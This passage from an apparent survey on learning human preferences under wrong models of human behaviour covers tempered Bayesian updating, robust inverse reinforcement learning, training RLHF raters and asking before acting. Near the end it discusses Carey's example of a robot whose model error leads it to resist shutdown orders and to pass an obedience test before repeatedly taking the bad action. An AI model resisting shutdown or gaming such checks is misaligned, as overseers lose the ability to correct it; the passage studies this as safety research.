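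For the office worker, the designer would need a much larger tolerance. The worker's behaviour has a KL divergence of 0.38 from that of the tea lover in the learner's model, which suggests an α of 1/0.38, or 2.6. The odds in favour of coffee would then never rise much above 2 to 1. But the learner would also remain unsure about someone who really prefers coffee and takes it 80% of the time. For that person, the odds would level off at about 9 to 1. Miller and Dunson say the main disadvantage of their method is that the learner stays less certain than it should be when the model is better than the designer feared.

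Grünwald and van Ommen choose the power from the data with an algorithm called SafeBayes. It tries a range of powers and scores each one as follows:

1. Go through the observations in order and compute the weakened posterior from the earlier ones.
2. Draw single models from this posterior and calculate their average log loss on the next observation.
3. Add up these losses over all the observations.

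SafeBayes then uses the power with the lowest total. Scoring each model separately matters because a blend of wrong models can predict well even when no single model in it does. In the curve-fitting example, SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 and predicted well. When the model was right, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian inference.

It would not help with the office worker. The coffee lover in the learner's model predicts the worker's mornings better than the tea lover does, so the learner reduces its loss fastest by becoming sure that the worker is the coffee lover. On average, a power of 1 does this best.

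None of these powers changes which reward function fits best. If all reward functions start out equally likely, the learner's best guess is the same for every η above zero. Weakening the evidence therefore helps only if the learner acts differently when it is unsure.

A noise floor weakens only the strongest evidence. The learner assumes that people act completely at random a small share of the time, so it treats no action as nearly impossible. SABL's error rate ε works this way. With ε = 0.05, a single piece of praise can shift the odds by at most a factor of 19.

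Suppose a learner assumes a β of 5, and the person mistakenly picks the worse of two options whose values differ by 1. The learner would treat this as 148-to-1 evidence for the opposite preference, and it would take eight correct answers to harder questions, each worth 2 to 1, to outweigh it. If the learner also assumes that people choose at random 10% of the time, the mistake counts as 17-to-1 evidence, and five such answers are enough. This assumption barely helps when the learner systematically misreads the person. It would reduce the odds from the three misread silences from 232 to 1 to only about 130 to 1, because each silence is fairly weak evidence on its own.

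### Starting from rationality and learning the deviations

Some researchers try to combine the advantages of structured and flexible models by starting with a rational model and letting data change part of it. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes a small change of this kind by replacing the constant β with a function of the situation, so the model can describe a person who is careful at a junction and careless on an empty road.

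This function needs limits because, in the model, choices depend only on β multiplied by the difference in value. If β can take any value in any situation, the learner can no longer compare the strength of preferences across situations. Even with that freedom, a model with positive β cannot describe a tea lover who mostly drinks coffee.

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make a larger change. Boltzmann rationality treats every choice as a fresh draw, so when the reward is known, a person's past mistakes say nothing about their next one. Laidlaw and Dragan describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still predicts route B on the fifth day. They assume instead that a person picks a whole policy π, which is a rule for acting in every situation, with probability

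P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. Better policies are more likely, but whatever policy a person has, they keep to it.

Suppose route B is worth 1 more than route A and β is 1. The Boltzmann model gives route A a probability of 27% every day. With the reward of a single trip and the preference for consistent habits that Laidlaw and Dragan use, their model gives route A a probability of 33% on the first day and about 95% after four days on that route.

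For larger problems, a neural network approximates the distribution. It receives the situation and a list of random numbers, and each list produces a different policy. Training pushes the network to produce policies that get high reward and differ from one another. This training needs no human data if the reward is known. A second network then learns from 50,000 simulated games to predict a player's next action from their earlier ones.

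Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. On all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted people no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as a network trained on other people's games, although its only data on human play came from the current game, which lasted about three minutes. The Boltzmann model failed partly because players were standing still in more than half of the data. With those moments removed, it predicted better, but still worse than the other two.

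They also trained artificial partners with each human model and paired them with a simulated player that imitated people. Partners trained with the new model did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann rationality. Surprisingly, giving the partners a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference.

In all of these tests the reward was known, and Laidlaw and Dragan left the inference of unknown rewards to future work. Their model would make that inference more cautious. Suppose the learner thinks either route might be worth 1 more to the walker than the other. Under the Boltzmann model, four days on route A count 55 to 1 in favour of A. If people keep strictly to their habits, the four days result from one decision and count only 2.7 to 1. To learn more, the learner has to see the walker in new situations.

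Theories from psychology can supply the structure too. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019) trains a neural network on choices simulated from psychological models before training it on human choices. *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans* (2024) starts from the theory that people decide by recalling similar situations. It replaces the theory's fixed formulas with neural networks, which represented people's decisions significantly better. Both papers, like the work on Centaur, are about predicting decisions, not inferring goals.

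### Planning for the worst case

A cautious designer might list the ways the model could be wrong and choose the plan with the best worst-case result. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies this approach to a learner that watches an expert in one environment and has to act in another.

Their simplest example can be pictured as an icy path. An expert who takes the path reaches a hut 90% of the time and slides into a ditch 10% of the time. The hut gives a reward of 1 per step from then on, and the ditch gives −1. A robot with better grip never slides. If it uses the maximum entropy method, it tries to match how often the expert ended up in each place, so it deliberately enters the ditch 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, it earns 7.2 instead of the 9 it could have earned by always going to the hut.

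Viano and colleagues have the robot train against an imaginary opponent, which takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst possible move. With a probability of 10%, the opponent accounts for all the visits to the ditch, so the robot learns to head for the hut every time. Once the opponent is gone, the robot earns the full 9.

They also prove that the standard learner's loss is at most

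γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest size of a reward and d, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how far the two environments differ. They call this bound tight, but in the example d is 0.2 and the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss and as large as the gap between the best and worst plans. Their general bound for the robust learner is weaker still, so most of the evidence for the method comes from the example and from simulations.

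In those simulations, the standard learner performed steadily worse as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust learner stayed close to the best possible result. When the two environments were similar, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one. The main comparisons used the opponent strength that worked best, but a designer has to choose the strength in advance. If the opponent is too weak, the robust learner has much the same problem as the standard learner.

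The method needs no extra data from the expert, but the experts in these experiments had no biases and differed from the learner only in their surroundings. Applying the same idea to human models means choosing which biases to guard against, and a single unlikely model can then determine the plan. Suppose nine of ten equally likely models imply that a passenger would gain 10 minutes' worth of value from taking the motorway, and the tenth implies that the passenger is afraid of motorways and would lose 15. A worst-case planner takes the slow road, although the motorway is better by 7.5 on average. If the set includes every conceivable model of how people plan, then by Armstrong and Mindermann's result no plan is safe.

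### Changing how people give feedback

All these remedies adjust the learner. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* instead tries to make people behave more as the learner assumes. Participants compared short clips of a delivery van in a simple game whose scoring they had been taught. The researchers wanted some to judge clips by total reward and others by regret, the two rules Knox and colleagues had compared.

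They tried three methods. First, they displayed each clip's total reward or regret. This is impossible in practice because it requires knowing the reward function, but it shows how far people can be influenced. Second, they trained people to work out the right quantity themselves, and in a variation they trained people in the van game and tested them in a space game. Third, they changed only the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?", and the version for total reward was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"

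The table gives the share of choices that matched the intended rule, first without the intervention and then with it.

| Method | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people in a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

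Displaying the quantity had a clear effect for both rules, and so did training people in the same game. The other two methods worked only for total reward, perhaps because people already leaned towards the regret rule. People who learned the regret rule and then a new game also found it harder to concentrate, and the researchers suspect that they were tired.

In every experiment but the first, each group had only nine or ten people. The statistical tests treated their individual choices as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The researchers also excluded many participants who misunderstood the game or didn't pay attention. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the untrained group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

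Following the rule more closely did not always lead to a better reward function. People trained to judge clips by total reward did so, but a learner that assumed this rule often inferred rewards that led to poor driving. Most of the clips were three moves long, and adding the same amount to the reward for every move changes the totals of two such clips equally. So the comparisons gave little information about whether the van should finish quickly or keep driving, however closely people followed the rule. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip ended early.

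Training people may change the preferences that the learner is supposed to measure. The researchers say that it changes only how people express their preferences, but their experiment could not test this because they had told participants what to value. One result supports the concern. People trained to judge by total reward largely applied that rule, even though they rated their agreement with it at only 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for regret. If a rater cares about something that the rule leaves out, such as a near miss with a pedestrian, training them to ignore it removes that information from the data, and even a learner with a better model could not recover it.

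Training also made participants take about twice as long, so the same budget pays for about half as many raters. Changing the question costs nothing but had a smaller effect.

### Asking before acting

A learner that is unsure what someone wants can ask, or leave the decision to them. Suppose the assistant that might take Alice's paper off her calendar gains 1 by removing it if she does not care about the paper and loses 10 if she does, and that asking her first loses 0.5. Asking is better than removing it without asking when the expected loss from a mistake exceeds 0.5, which happens when the chance that she cares is above 5%.

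If a wrong human model has led the assistant to odds of 232 to 1 that she does not care, it puts the chance that she does care at 0.4% and deletes the paper without asking. A power of 0.5 weakens the evidence, so the odds fall to 15 to 1 and the chance that she cares rises to 6%. The assistant's best guess is still that she does not care, but it now asks before deleting the paper, which prevents the harm.

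Sometimes a robot can't learn a person's goal by watching for longer and needs to ask. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that even a perfectly rational person may be unable to make their goal clear if the robot assumes the person is acting alone. Suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, and all of them are among the m best actions for another goal. Seeing one of them multiplies the odds of the true goal by only m/k. In their blocks example this factor is 2, which is far too small for an assistant that needs to be 95% sure.

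Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in 2017 that a robot uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision to switch it off is evidence of what they want. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that this reason can disappear if the robot's model contains an error.

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The person knows θ, and the robot considers both values equally likely. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects the risky action to be worth at least 2 whatever θ is, so nothing the person says about θ can change its decision.

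The robot is uncertain about the wrong thing, so it would take an order to shut down as evidence that θ is probably 1, which makes the risky action look even better. In the 5% of cases where θ is 1 and the robot has the error, the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

The person can do better if the programmers make the robot obey every shutdown order. The person can then ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This gets them 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9. But a robot with the error will, if it can, avoid the situations in which it has to obey. Rewarding the robot for shutting down can make even a correct robot shut down for no reason. Compensating it for exactly what it loses by shutting down also fails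 if it gains anything by avoiding the shutdown button.

Carey raises a similar objection to the test in which a robot obeys for an initial period and checks whether its model explains the orders. If the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, its prediction appears correct each time the person orders the good one. It passes the test and then repeatedly performs the bad one.

These examples are deliberately simple, and an error that reverses a sign is an extreme case, but they show that a safeguard against a wrong model should not depend on that model. Carey recommends combining a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately with a learner that has no incentive to disable or avoid it. How to build such a learner remained an open problem in the paper.

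### Choosing a remedy

With little data, even a wrong model may do limited harm, because the learner's estimates are still uncertain. By Miller and Dunson's formula, the distortion starts to matter roughly when the number of observations approaches one divided by its KL divergence. That is over a thousand tosses for the coin and about three mornings for the office worker. A designer who expects only small deviations and has a few dozen observations can reasonably keep a simple model. With thousands of observations, it makes more sense to add models or learn the deviations, provided the observations come from varied situations.

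If mistakes do little harm and people can correct them, acting on the best guess is usually better than being cautious every time. The more harm a mistake would do, the more certain the learner should be before it acts. If the loss from deleting Alice's paper were 100 instead of 10, the assistant should ask whenever it estimates more than a 0.5% chance that she cares. Few human models are accurate enough to justify that much confidence, so for decisions like this it is safer to require permission whatever the learner has inferred. Worst-case planning is more useful where there is no time to ask, as in traffic, and where the designer can name the likely errors.

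Differences between people limit how much data from one person helps a learner model another. If a thousand people make five choices each, the learner gets plenty of evidence about common habits but little about any one person's goals. It can use the pooled data to decide which human models are plausible and then update separately for each person, much as Laidlaw and Dragan's model adapts to a player within a single game. Developers can instead train all raters to follow one rule, which makes the answers easier to combine but can hide disagreements the developers need to know about.
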